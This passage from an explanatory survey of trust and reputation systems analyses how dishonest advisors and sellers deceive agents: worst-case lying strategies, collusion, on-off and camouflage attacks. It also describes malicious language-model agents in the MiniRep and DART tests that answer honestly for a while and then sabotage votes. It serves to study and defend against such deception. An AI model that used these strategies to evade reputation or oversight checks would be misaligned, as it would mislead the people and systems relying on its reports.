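Suppose the advisor turns half of its bad outcomes into good ones and reports eight good deliveries out of ten. The equation gives a true count of six, since reporting half of the four bad deliveries as good brings the total to eight. TRAVOS would have shrunk this report toward 0.5 and cut its weight, whereas PRep keeps the weight of all ten deliveries and changes only the proportion of good ones.

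PRep updates its estimate as if the agent had seen the corrected record for itself. This is a little overconfident because the advisor changes outcomes at random, so five or seven good deliveries could easily have led to the same report.

Haghpanah and desJardins measured the benefit in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Agents that used only direct experience averaged 1.89 points per round. PRep agents averaged 2.17 with reports from a biased advisor and 2.18 with reports from an unbiased one.

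In another experiment, the agent had played ten rounds with a partner and also received reports on that partner from ten advisors. The average error in estimating the partner's competence (how reliably it carried out the move it intended) was 0.078 with TRAVOS and 0.043 with PRep. Average earnings were 2.09 with TRAVOS and 2.26 with PRep. PRep did better even though the researchers gave TRAVOS the partner's inclination to keep its commitments, which PRep had to estimate. PRep's advantage disappeared once the agent had played about 30 rounds with the partner, because by then the agent hardly needed advice.

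PRep can miss an advisor's bias if it learns from reports on a partner whose behavior hides that bias. For example, an optimistic advisor cannot exaggerate how often a partner cooperates if that partner always does, so its reports look honest. In one test of 100 advisors, PRep classed about 28 as unbiased when only about seven were. Using reports on several partners reduces this problem.

The method also assumes that an advisor has the same bias toward everyone, which is doubtful in a market where the advisor competes with some firms and buys from others. The advisor must also not know which suppliers the agent has already dealt with. Otherwise, it could report truthfully on those suppliers, which the agent can check, and lie about the rest.

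Haghpanah and desJardins criticize BLADE for working well only with advisors that are extremely honest or extremely dishonest, and for discounting one that is honest 70% of the time. Some discount is correct, because any single rating is weaker evidence if the advisor reverses 30% of its ratings at random. PRep can extract more information only because it assumes that all of an advisor's changes go in one direction, and its correction is wrong if they don't.

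#### Ratings on different scales

BLADE needs outcomes in separate categories, such as "on time", "one day late" and "one week late". HABIT, which Teacy, Luck and colleagues developed later, can also use continuous measures, such as delivery time in hours. It models each advisor's opinions and, separately, how those opinions relate to what the agent experiences. If an advisor consistently gives three stars to suppliers that the agent would give five, HABIT learns the difference and adjusts for it. In experiments with outcomes in categories, which both systems can use, HABIT was up to twice as accurate as BLADE at predicting how much an agent would gain from dealing with a supplier.

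HABIT is flexible, but like TRAVOS, BLADE and PRep, it can learn how to interpret an advisor's reports only from suppliers that both the advisor and the agent have dealt with. In a market with thousands of suppliers, a small manufacturer's agent may share only one or two with any given advisor. Correcting reports is most useful to an agent that shares many suppliers with its advisors but has little experience of the supplier it is asking about. Before relying on its advisors' reports to order 2,000 pumps, the purchasing agent could build this overlap by placing a few small orders with suppliers they know well.

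## How much dishonest advisors can hide

BLADE copes well with advisors that reverse every rating, but badly with one that lies about a single seller. Testing a method against a few kinds of liar therefore doesn't show how it will handle other kinds. *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2015) instead looks for the worst possible way to lie and calculates what a receiver could still learn. By this measure, the worst liar is one whose reports give the receiver as little information as possible. An advisor that always says the opposite of the truth is less harmful, because a receiver that knows this can reverse its reports.

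### Measuring what a report reveals

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity *X* can take several values, each with probability P(*x*), its entropy is

H(*X*) = −Σ P(*x*) log₂ P(*x*).

A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with four equally likely answers has 2 bits. If one of two answers has a probability of 90%, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because there is less left to find out.

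Let *O* be what the advisor observed and *R* what it reports. The *information leakage* of the report is the amount by which it reduces the receiver's uncertainty about *O*, on average:

leakage = H(*O*) − H(*O* | *R*),

where H(*O* | *R*) is the average entropy that remains after the receiver hears the report. Despite the name, the receiver wants as much leakage as possible. An honest report on one delivery leaks 1 bit if the delivery was equally likely to be good or bad. A report from a liar that always reverses the truth also leaks 1 bit, provided the receiver knows the liar's habit. A coin flip leaks nothing.

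### When reports become worthless

An advisor has dealt with the supplier *n* times, and *O* is the number of good deliveries, from 0 to *n*. With probability *p* the advisor is honest and reports *O*. Otherwise it is strategic, and may choose its report by any rule, including one that sometimes tells the truth. Wang and colleagues prove that strategic advisors can make reports worthless exactly when

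*p* ≤ 1 / (*n* + 1).

A report is worthless if it is equally likely whatever the advisor saw. An advisor that saw two good deliveries reports "two" with probability at least *p*, because an honest one always would. For "two" to be worthless, advisors that saw any other number must also report it with probability at least *p*. If all *n* + 1 possible reports are worthless, an advisor makes each of them with probability at least *p*, whatever it saw. These probabilities add up to 1, so (*n* + 1) × *p* cannot exceed 1.

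Conversely, if *p* is at or below the threshold, liars can make every report have probability 1/(*n* + 1), whatever they saw. They do this by telling the truth with probability (1/(*n* + 1) − *p*) / (1 − *p*) and dividing the remaining probability equally among the false reports.

With one dealing, dishonest advisors can hide the truth completely if they make up at least half of all advisors. If half the advisors are honest and the rest reverse the truth, a report of a good delivery is right half the time, so it gives the receiver no information.

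With three dealings there are four possible reports, so the threshold drops to one quarter. Suppose only 40% of advisors are honest. Liars hide the most about what they saw by picking one of the three false counts at random. If an advisor then reports two good deliveries, there is a 40% chance that it saw two and a 20% chance for each of the other counts. The reported count is still twice as likely as any other, even though most advisors are lying, because the liars spread their reports over the three false counts.

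The receiver may not learn much, however. These are the figures when 40% of advisors are honest:

| Dealings | Threshold for *p* | Leakage from an honest advisor | Leakage in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 bit | None |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 0.09 | 3.46 bits | 0.50 bits |

#### Why the best liar sometimes tells the truth

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a game played with one ace, one king and one queen, in which the highest card wins. Alice holds the king and asks Bob what he has. If Bob always lies, Alice knows that he has the ace when he says "the queen". To keep her uncertain, he must sometimes say "the queen" when he has it.

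Dishonest advisors can also reveal information by always lying when few advisors are honest. If only 10% are honest and the rest never tell the truth, a report of "two" is good evidence that the count was not two. With three dealings, liars can prevent this by telling the truth one time in six. When the share of honest advisors is at or above the threshold, they already supply enough true reports, so a liar that wants to hide what it saw should always lie.

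Hiding what the advisor saw differs slightly from hiding how reliable the supplier is. The threshold is the same for both, but above it the best strategies differ. In one example, advisors have two dealings each and two thirds of them are honest. Lying at random leaks 0.22 bits about the supplier's reliability, while a better strategy leaks 0.19. Under the better strategy, a liar that saw no good deliveries reports two good ones about 71% of the time and one about 29% of the time, because the bigger lie does more to disguise a bad supplier.

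#### What the threshold assumes

The receiver must know *p* and *n*. Knowing *n* is realistic if a marketplace records who bought from whom, and it prevents advisors from falsely claiming thousands of dealings. The receiver must also consider every count equally likely before the report. All advisors have the same *n* and *p*, and lie independently by the same rule.

Leakage measures what a receiver could learn if it knew the rule advisors use to choose their reports, so the least informative lie is not always the most harmful. If 70% of advisors reverse the truth about a single delivery, their reports leak 0.12 bits. A receiver that knows this can be right 70% of the time, but one that believes the reports will be wrong 70% of the time.

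The threshold also applies to a single report. If the receiver can later check whether each yes-or-no report was true, the threshold halves with every further report, as Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016) show in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*

### When honest advisors disagree

So far every honest advisor has reported exactly what the receiver would have concluded. Wang, Muller and colleagues, in *Information Theoretical Analysis of Unfair Rating Attacks under Subjectivity*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, there are three possible ratings, and honest advisors choose among them with these probabilities (the labels are added here):

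| What the receiver would conclude | Rates "good" | Rates "fair" | Rates "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Poor | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The same proof works with one change. To make the rating "poor" uninformative, liars have to make it as common for every supplier as honest advisors make it for poor suppliers, so its probability must be at least 0.70 × *p*. The largest entries in the three columns are 0.70, 0.40 and 0.70, so the threshold for *p* is 1 / (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.70), or 0.56. Liars can therefore hide everything once they make up 44% of the advisors, compared with two thirds if all honest advisors shared the receiver's taste.

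Grouping advisors by their past behavior is more promising than asking them to rate delivery time, packaging and price separately. Wang and colleagues prove that grouping never reduces the information a receiver can expect to get, and usually increases it. Separate ratings don't necessarily help, since advisors can have different expectations about each aspect.

### How trust systems fared against the worst liars

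Knowing the worst strategy lets a receiver correct for it. Suppose an advisor has a 50% chance of being honest and reports that a supplier made eight good deliveries out of ten. If liars pick a false count at random, there is a 50% chance that the advisor saw eight and a 5% chance for each of the ten other counts. Averaging the beta formula over these possibilities gives the supplier an expected reliability of 0.61, compared with 0.75 if the receiver simply believed the report. Wang and colleagues call this method *induced trust computation*.

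They compared it with TRAVOS, BLADE and MET, which uses simulated evolution to cope with several kinds of attack. In each run, they picked a supplier's reliability at random, generated an advisor's report after three or ten dealings, and scored each system by the probability it assigned to the true reliability.

Above the threshold, the corrected method beat all three systems. TRAVOS and MET at first became less accurate as the share of honest advisors rose, because their confidence rose faster than the reports justified. They caught up only when nearly every advisor was honest. However, the comparison heavily favored the corrected method, which had the true value of *p* and the liars' exact strategy.

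Wang and colleagues also ran two fairer tests. In the first, they generated 90 random lying strategies and blended them with the worst case in varying proportions. The corrected method still assumed the worst case, but it came closer to the truth than the other systems. In the second, it had to use the estimates of *p* that TRAVOS or MET produced. It was more accurate than whichever system supplied the estimate, against both worst-case and other liars, although errors in the estimates kept it from matching the true probabilities. TRAVOS and MET were evidently losing accuracy both in estimating honesty and in using those estimates.

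### What liars gain by colluding

*Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2015) examines how much more dishonest advisors can hide when they coordinate their stories than when they lie independently. It considers *m* advisors, of which *k* are colluding. The receiver knows *k* but not which advisors they are. Each advisor has one yes-or-no observation, with both answers equally likely, so the advisors would leak *m* bits in total if all were honest.

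Only *k* advisors can lie, so the truth differs from the reports in at most *k* places. The colluders do best if they make every such possibility equally likely. The smallest possible leakage is therefore

*m* − log₂(C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *k*)),

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* advisors out of *m*.

For four advisors, two of them colluding, there are 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 possibilities, and the leakage is 4 − log₂ 11, or about 0.54 bits. The colluders achieve this if both lie with probability 6/11, both tell the truth with probability 1/11, and each lies alone with probability 2/11. Each therefore tells the truth 3/11 of the time.

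Collusion helped the liars hide surprisingly little extra information. With ten liars among 30 advisors, the reports leaked at least 4.379 of the 30 bits if the liars acted independently and at least 4.340 if they colluded.

Collusion can still harm an ordinary receiver. The measure assumes that the receiver knows the colluders' strategy, and it separately counts the information about what each advisor saw. Twenty liars that all praise one bad supplier can still overwhelm TRAVOS, which doesn't account for coordination among advisors.

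Wang and colleagues also found that researchers had been testing their systems against fairly weak attacks. In one published test, 20 of 100 advisors gave unfair praise, which leaks 61 bits. By the formula above, the strongest attack by 20 colluders would leak only about 31. With 80 attackers, unfair praise still leaks 11 bits, while the strongest attack leaks almost none. Passing such a test may show only that a system can handle predictable unfair praise.

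### Should a receiver block suspicious advisors?

Many systems exclude suspicious advisors, for example with the majority filter or by ignoring advisors whose trust score falls below some limit. Muller, Wang and colleagues (2016) argue in *How to Use Information Theory to Mitigate Unfair Rating Attacks* that excluding advisors can only make a system less robust.

They first prove that leakage limits how accurate any estimate can be, however the receiver combines its reports. They then use the fact from information theory that learning one more thing never increases uncertainty on average. A receiver therefore can't raise the limit on its accuracy by blocking an advisor. It loses nothing if the advisor is so suspicious that its reports could be worthless, but blocking less suspicious advisors throws information away. They conclude that unless suspicion is extremely high, blocking is "either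 useless or counterproductive".

The theorem describes a perfect receiver, which doesn't need to block anyone because it already gives nearly worthless reports almost no weight. Real receivers misjudge the weights, as TRAVOS did with the 20 liars that praised one bad supplier. Blocking the liars would have helped, but accounting for the possibility that they shared a lie would have been better. If an agent can't estimate how its advisors lie, excluding the worst of them is a reasonable precaution.

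The way a receiver chooses whom to exclude can also introduce confirmation bias. In *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations*, Muller, Liu and Zhang criticize systems that do this by discounting a claim because it differs from what the receiver expected.

The advice changes if the agent can use only a few reports, perhaps because each takes money or time to get. Muller and colleagues then recommend that the agent first ask the advisors it suspects least, and choose the newer advisor if two seem equally honest. A newcomer with no record and an advisor with five accurate and five inaccurate reports both score 0.5 on the beta formula. One more accurate report raises the newcomer to 0.67 but the other only to 0.54, so asking the newcomer helps the agent learn faster whom to consult next time. The agent can also skip any advisor that has never dealt with the supplier, because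 even an honest one would have nothing to report.

### Decisions that are safe whatever liars report

A purchasing agent usually doesn't know its advisors' lying strategies, and making the right choice matters more to it than how much information it gets. *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information* (Wang, Muller and Sun, 2024) therefore analyses the decision itself. A decision rule is *ε-robust* if it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the malicious sources report. These sources may know the rule and adapt to it. Honest sources always report the right answer.

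Suppose the agent asks three advisors which of several suppliers can deliver on time. Cedar is honest with probability 0.8, Elm with 0.7 and Fir with 0.6, all independently. If Cedar names one supplier while Elm and Fir both name another, either side could be the honest one. No rule can guarantee the right answer in both cases, so the agent has to choose which case to protect. The eight possible cases form four such pairs:

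| Honest advisors | Probability | Opposite case | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.336 | None | 0.024 |
| Cedar and Elm | 0.224 | Fir only | 0.036 |
| Cedar and Fir | 0.144 | Elm only | 0.056 |
| Cedar only | 0.096 | Elm and Fir | 0.084 |

Wang and colleagues' rule, *Most Probable Realisation*, selects the most likely set of honest sources that fits the reports and accepts what those sources report. In this example, it protects all four cases on the left, which guarantees 80% accuracy. A majority vote would protect "Elm and Fir" instead of "Cedar only" and guarantee 78.8%. When sources are independent, no fixed rule guarantees higher accuracy than Most Probable Realisation.

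In this example the rule always follows Cedar, even though Elm and Fir are each honest more often than not. Their reports still carry information, so this is not blocking. If they contradict Cedar, the agent has much less reason to be confident and may prefer not to order at all. If all three advisors were honest with probability 0.7, the rule would follow the majority and guarantee 78.4%, compared with 70% for any one of them alone.

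When other sources are available, the rule ignores any source that is more likely malicious than honest. A standard weighted vote would give such a source a negative weight, so that its support for an answer counts against that answer. This works against a liar that always reverses the truth, but a malicious source that knows its weight is negative can mislead the vote by giving the right answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, three sources are honest with probabilities 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42. The first says B and the second says A. The third source, the least trustworthy, then decides the outcome, because the weighted vote chooses A if it says B and B if it says A.

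The problem becomes much harder when sources' honesty is linked, for example because one attacker controls several accounts. Finding the best rule is then NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a practical amount of time. Most Probable Realisation still has a guarantee, but not always the best one. In one example it guarantees 50%, while following a single well-chosen source guarantees 60%. In simulations with up to 11 sources, a search that repeatedly improved an initial rule generally did best, and majority voting was clearly the worst.

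Choosing at random can also help. Suppose that among 11 sources there is a 12% chance that all are honest, a 5% chance for each group of ten that exactly those ten are honest, and a 0.1% chance for each group of four that exactly those four are honest. The best fixed rule guarantees a 79% chance of being right. An agent that picks at random among all answers with at least four supporters is right at least 83.5% of the time, because seven liars can give only one false answer enough supporters.

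These guarantees depend on the probability that each source is honest, which Wang and colleagues take as given. They also assume that honest sources never make mistakes, though a cautious agent can allow for mistakes by lowering its estimate of a source's honesty. If the agent bases that estimate on past reports, a malicious source can raise it by telling the truth for a while.

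## Sources that build a good record and then lie

Suppose a courier's agent has correctly told the purchasing agent when each of 50 shipments would arrive, then lies about the 51st. Before the lie, its record is identical to that of an honest agent with 50 correct reports, so any score based only on the record is the same for both. The score can fall only after the purchasing agent discovers the lie.

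An *on-off attack* exploits this delay. The attacker behaves honestly to earn a good record, then uses it to deceive. Jøsang and Ismail compare reputation to an asset that its owner can cash in. In their example, three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other favorably. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious.

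### How many lies a good record buys

The beta formula is easy to exploit because, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) explain, it treats an agent's behavior as a fixed probability. Suppose the purchasing agent believes any source with a score of at least 0.8. After 50 honest reports, the courier's score is 51/52, or 0.98. After 11 lies it is still 51/63, or 0.81, so the agent also believes the twelfth lie. The score then drops to 51/64, just under 0.80.

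A longer record allows more lies, roughly one for every four honest reports, so a courier with 500 honest reports could tell 125. After that, one honest report brings its score back to 0.80, and it can tell one lie for every four honest reports indefinitely. The agent accepted that rate of lying when it chose 0.8 as its limit, but it presumably expected the lies to fall at random, whereas the courier can save them for the most important shipments.

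These counts also assume that the agent discovers each lie immediately. If discovery takes two weeks, the agent accepts every lie the source tells in that time.

### Forgetting old evidence

An obvious remedy is to give old evidence less weight. Jøsang and Ismail use a *forgetting factor*, λ, which is a number from 0 to 1. The receiver multiplies its counts of good and bad outcomes by λ before adding each new outcome:

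new count = λ × old count + latest outcome,

where the latest outcome adds 1 to one count and 0 to the other. A factor of 1 forgets nothing, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest outcome. With a factor of 0.9, an outcome loses about half its weight after seven more have arrived.

The courier's 50 honest reports then count as 9.9 good outcomes, which gives a score of 0.92. One lie lowers the score to 0.83 and a second lowers it to 0.76, so the agent believes two lies instead of twelve.

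| Forgetting factor | Score after 50 honest reports | Lies believed before the score falls below 0.8 | Most outcomes that can ever count | Honest reports needed to reach 0.8 after 50 lies and nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 12 | No limit | 203 |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 7 | 50 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 2 | 10 | 19 |

The last two columns show the drawback. With a factor of 0.9, the agent is as uncertain about a supplier with a thousand deliveries as about one with ten. If the supplier delivers on time 80% of the time, the agent's confidence in its estimate, as TRAVOS defines confidence, stays around 58% however long they do business. The agent would therefore keep asking for advice it should no longer need. Two misread dates in a row would also push a perfectly honest courier's score below 0.8.

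Forgetting also makes the agent quicker to forgive. A source that has done nothing but lie can win back the agent's belief with 19 honest reports instead of 203, which helps an attacker as much as a source that has reformed. With a factor of 0.9, a courier that lies whenever its score is at least 0.8 settles into lying once in every six reports, compared with once in every five when the agent forgets nothing. Forgetting therefore greatly shortens the first run of lies but only slightly reduces how often a source can lie if it spaces its lies out.

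#### Losing trust faster than gaining it

The receiver could instead forget good behavior quickly and bad behavior slowly. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) compares an ordinary average of a device's past scores, which favors recent behavior, with one that gives the old average more weight whenever the device is behaving well. As an attacking device switched between good and bad behavior, its ordinary score swung between high and low. Its score under the other method stayed low and rose only very slowly, even during 200 periods of continuous good behavior.

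A simple version counts every lie as five bad outcomes and forgets nothing. The courier with 50 honest reports then gets three lies past the agent instead of twelve. To stay at 0.8 after that, it has to make 20 honest reports for every lie. Unlike forgetting, this limits an attacker in the long run. But an honest source that is wrong in one report out of 20 ends up with a score of 0.79, so the agent stops believing it. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) reduces this problem by making the penalty grow with the number of bad transactions, so a first error lowers the score less than a tenth error does.

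Another option is to make trust slow to build. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) adds a correction to its trust formula so that a server can't earn a high score from a few good interactions. This also delays honest newcomers, and an attacker that expects a large enough gain can still find the wait worthwhile.

An attacker can also keep doing some honest work during an attack. In a test of *DART* (2026), a reputation system for teams of language-model agents, three malicious agents attacked from round 30. One agent's score fell from 0.50 to 0.06 within two rounds. The other two still did some honest work, and their scores fell more gradually. The system had isolated all three by round 65, but the team's success rate dropped to 87.6% in the meantime.

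Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a malicious agent can always find a cycle of cooperating and cheating that it can repeat forever against four well-known kinds of trust model, including probabilistic ones, whatever their settings. No fixed cycle works forever against a fifth model, AER, for which they proved that the number of cooperative acts needed to reach a given level of trust increases with each cycle. An attacker could still try to lengthen its honest periods, but each round of cheating would then require more cooperation than the last.

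### Testing trust systems against sellers that want to profit

Researchers had usually tested trust systems against sellers that cheat at random. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, built sellers that plan their cheating. The simulated market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers that cheated half the time at random, and 250 that followed a strategy. Honest sellers kept a quarter of the price as profit, while sellers that shipped nothing kept all of it, so one fraudulent sale earned as much as four honest ones. Buyers found out 14 days later whether a seller had cheated them.

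One group of strategic sellers dealt honestly for 45 days and then cheated for 15, about as long as the first complaints took to appear. After that, they abandoned their accounts and started again under new names. Another group was honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, while keeping the ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum.

Kerr and Cohen ran each strategy against five systems. Besides the beta system and TRAVOS, they tested Tran and Cohen's system, in which buyers use only their own experience, and Yu and Singh's, in which a buyer with too little experience asks its neighbors, who may refer it to others. In the fifth, Basic Trunits, a seller must put up trust units in proportion to the value of each sale, and loses them if it cheats. The table gives a cheating seller's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run:

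| System | Cheats at random | Honest for 45 days, then cheats for 15 | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 139% | 146% |
| Beta | 63% | 59% | 126% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 74% | 225% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 270% | 200% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 101% | 35% |

Building a record and then cheating worked less well against the beta system and TRAVOS than Kerr and Cohen had expected. The first round succeeded, but by the second, buyers had identified reliable sellers and preferred them to accounts with no history. An on-off attacker needs customers during its honest phase and may not find any if established competitors are serving them well.

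Cheating only on large sales was more effective, because these versions of the beta system and TRAVOS counted a ten-dollar sale and a thousand-dollar sale equally. Jøsang and Ismail's original paper allowed weighting feedback by the value of the transaction. Basic Trunits does something similar, and cheating only on large sales was unprofitable against it.

TRAVOS did much worse than the simpler beta system here. Kerr and Cohen say this was partly because it discounted advisors' reports, which slowed the spread of useful warnings in a market where every buyer reported honestly. Because TRAVOS buyers ask for advice only when they lack experience of a seller, a loyal customer won't hear that the seller has begun to cheat others.

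Sellers that ran several strategies at once from separate accounts earned 2.9 to 68 times as much as honest sellers. One of these strategies was to cheat from the first day and then whitewash. The sellers didn't need to know which trust system the buyers used, since an unsuccessful account cost them nothing. The test was harsh in that two thirds of the sellers in this market were dishonest. It was easier in other ways, because Kerr and Cohen didn't tune the lengths of the honest and cheating periods, and the buyers never lied to one another.

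### Is pretending to be honest the worst a liar can do?

Advisors, like sellers, can build a good record and then lie. In a *camouflage attack*, an advisor gives a number of honest reports and lies from then on. Wang and colleagues (2016) asked whether any attack that changes over time could hide more information from the receiver. They studied advisors that make a series of yes-or-no reports and measured harm by information leakage, as in their work on fixed lying strategies.

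The answer depends on how well the receiver can check past reports. A *blind* receiver never learns whether a past report was true, and an *aware* receiver always does. A *general* receiver judges each past report correctly with some fixed probability, for example because its tastes differ from the advisor's.

Suppose half of all advisors are honest and each makes five reports, which would leak 5 bits if all advisors told the truth. Wang and colleagues' results give these figures:

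| Dishonest advisors' strategy | Leakage to a blind receiver | Leakage to an aware receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest reports, then three lies | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Five lies | None | 4 bits |
| Worst possible for that receiver | None | 1.5 bits |

An advisor gains nothing from camouflage against a blind receiver. The receiver can't tell that the first two reports were true, so they don't increase its trust in the advisor, and they reveal two bits to it.

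An aware receiver loses only one bit of information to camouflage, no matter when the lying starts. Once it catches the first lie, it knows what kind of advisor it has and can reverse every later report. The worst attack prevents this by making the advisor unpredictable. The advisor's first report is true with probability 15/31. As long as the advisor keeps telling the truth, the probability that its next report is true falls, reaching zero on the fifth report. After its first lie, each report is equally likely to be true or false, so catching that lie doesn't help the receiver interpret later reports.

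Some pretense can therefore hurt a receiver that checks past reports, but only if the advisor is honest less than half the time from the start. Wang and colleagues found that for general receivers, too, camouflage is less harmful than lying every time. They also found that even slightly reliable hindsight is valuable. To hide everything over five reports from a receiver that judges past reports a little better than chance, 31 out of every 32 advisors must be dishonest, instead of half.

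This seems to contradict the courier example, in which honest reports let the courier lie twelve times, but the two calculations assume different receivers. Leakage is calculated for a receiver that knows the advisors' strategy and would distrust the courier after one lie, whereas the beta formula counts that lie as one bad outcome among 51. Leakage also gives every report equal weight, so two honest reports about gaskets outweigh one lie about 2,000 pumps. Camouflage therefore remains a serious threat to a purchasing agent that uses an ordinary scoring rule and places orders of very different sizes.

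### Checking the current answer as well as the record

If a source's record can't reveal its first lie, the receiver can examine the report itself before relying on it. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to *multi-agent debate*, in which several language-model agents answer the same question, may discuss it, and then combine their answers into one. The agents are the sources here, and they report answers instead of facts about a supplier.

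One of their examples asks for the center of the circle *x*² − 6*x* + *y*² + 2*y* = 9. Completing the squares gives (*x* − 3)² + (*y* + 1)² = 19, so the center is (3, −1). Seven honest agents give that answer, and three malicious ones with excellent records all answer (3, 1). If the system weights votes by past performance, the wrong answer wins when the three attackers together outweigh the seven honest agents, which requires each attacker to have, on average, more than 2.3 times the weight of an honest agent. That could happen if the honest agents run on weak models that often get such problems wrong.

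MiniRep has three modules:

- The *Response Analyzer* scores each answer before the vote. A small language model, trained to recognize correct answers, normally supplies three quarters of the score, and agreement with the other agents supplies the rest. A separate program looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone already agrees. The module can block an answer that looks both wrong and manipulative.
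- The *Reputation-Aware Aggregator* starts from each agent's historical weight, then raises or lowers it according to the current answer. It limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, selects some of the agents, and takes a weighted vote.
- The *State Updater* revises the agents' records after the vote. A drop in quality moves an agent's recent score 30% of the way to the new value, while an improvement moves it only 8%. An agent with a blocked answer also faces a penalty for at least the next three tasks.

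Under the limit on shared models, three equally weighted agents on one model count as only 1.11 agents. Suppose the three attackers in the circle example share a model and have a weight of 3 each, while the seven honest agents have a weight of 1 each and all run on different models. The limit cuts the attackers' total from 9 to 3.3, so the honest agents win. But the limit also applies to honest agents. If those seven ran on three models, in groups of three, two and two, their total would drop to 3.2, and the attackers would win unless MiniRep caught the error by checking the answers.

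#### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested ten agents at a time, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets: competition mathematics (MATH), Python programming (HumanEval Pro) and labeling emotions in text (GoEmotions). Combining four mixes of strong and weak models, four choices of which agents were malicious, and seven attacks gave 112 attack conditions per dataset. In two of the attacks, the malicious agents answered honestly for the first 30 tasks. In others, they agreed on one wrong answer or changed a single arithmetic operation in a correct solution.

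On MATH, MiniRep averaged 61.95% accuracy under attack. The beta system, the best of the seven other methods, averaged 54.37%. MiniRep scored higher than all seven in 84 of the 112 conditions. With seven agents on strong models and three on weak ones, it came first in all 28 conditions.

Most of that lead has little to do with resisting attacks, however. With no attackers, MiniRep already led the best alternative, a simple majority vote, by 7.5 points (66.75% to 59.25%). The attacks lowered MiniRep's score by 4.80 points on average and the beta system's by only 0.88. MiniRep is better at picking correct answers to mathematics problems, probably because only it uses the small verifying model before the vote. The other reputation systems use the verifier's scores only afterward, to update their records. Zhang and colleagues didn't test MiniRep without the verifier, so it is unclear how much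 reputation itself contributes.

The two attacks that begin with honest answers test the idea most directly. In the eight such programming conditions that Zhang and colleagues report, MiniRep beat the best alternative by one to three points in five, tied in two, and lost by three points in one. The beta system also did respectably. When all three attackers switched from honest answers to constant sabotage, it scored at most four points lower than it did without attackers. Under the beta formula, 30 perfect answers offset about seven lies, and these attackers had 70 tasks left. An attacker that saved its lies for a few important tasks would be a harder test for both systems.

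MiniRep didn't get the best result in every test. On GoEmotions, it had the best exact-match accuracy under attack, but its F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct sets of labels, was 33.94%, compared with 34.87% for the beta system. In programming, its average lead under attack was only 0.23 points, and without attackers it did slightly worse than a majority vote. When all ten agents ran on weaker models, it scored 35.71% on MATH, just behind the beta system's 36.04%.

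The tests did not include the debate itself. Each agent answered once without seeing the others' answers, so an attacker had no chance to persuade honest agents to conform. MiniRep also gets no feedback on whether an answer was correct, and updates its records from its own quality scores. If the verifier repeatedly scores an honest agent's good answers as bad, that agent will lose influence, much like the honest advisor whose true warning sounded improbable.

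The limit on shared models requires knowing which agents use the same model. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable in a managed system, where a registry can list each agent's provider and model. They also assume that agents keep the same identity from task to task. In an open market, an attacker has an incentive to register three copies of one model as three different models.

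## How a community computes reputations and how fake identities distort them

An agent that relies only on its own records usually has to lose something before it learns that a partner cheats. If agents share what they learn, one agent that suffers a loss can warn all the others. In *Believing others*, Sen (2002) measured the value of such warnings in a simulated delivery business, then tested what happened when some of them were lies.

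### What shared opinions add

A hundred agents each had 500 packages to deliver from a central depot. Delivering a package three units away and returning took six units of time. Another agent already going that far could take the package along for only three extra units of time, so two agents that did each other this favor both saved time. Selfish agents asked for favors but never did any.

Cooperative agents kept a balance for every other agent: the time its favors had saved them, minus the time they had spent helping it. They granted a favor with

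probability = 1 / (1 + e^((*c* − β*a* − *b*) / τ)),

where *c* is the extra time the favor takes, *a* is the time an average delivery takes, *b* is the balance, and τ controls how gradually the probability changes. The number β sets how generous an agent is to strangers. When the balance is zero, the agent has an even chance of granting a favor that takes β times as long as an average delivery.

With β at 0.5, cooperative agents finished sooner than selfish ones unless about 80% or more of the agents were selfish. With β at 2, they helped strangers so readily that selfish agents did better in every mix. Sen kept this generous setting and let the cooperative agents share their balances:

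| Whose balances a cooperative agent adds up | What selfish agents report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | The truth | Selfish agents gain little |
| Everyone's | Bad balances for agents that helped them | Cooperation collapses once liars exceed about 50% |
| Everyone's | The same, plus praise for one another | Liars exploit the rest once they exceed about 20% |
| Only those of agents that have helped it | Either kind of lie | Liars gain little |

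Colluding was so effective because the cooperative agents simply added up the reports. Each colluder credited every other selfish agent with 10 units. With 20 colluders, each selfish agent therefore had 190 units of invented credit, and its total turned negative only after the 80 cooperative agents had lost an average of 2.4 units each to it. At worst, cooperative agents did about 75% more work than if they had never helped anyone.

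Under the rule in the last row, a listener listens only to agents that have given it more help than they have received. When half the agents were colluding liars, cooperative agents took about 1,630 units of time and the liars took 1,945, close to the 2,000 the liars would have needed with no help. Sharing also made learning faster, with cooperative agents pulling ahead after about 100 packages each, compared with about 500 when they relied on their own experience.

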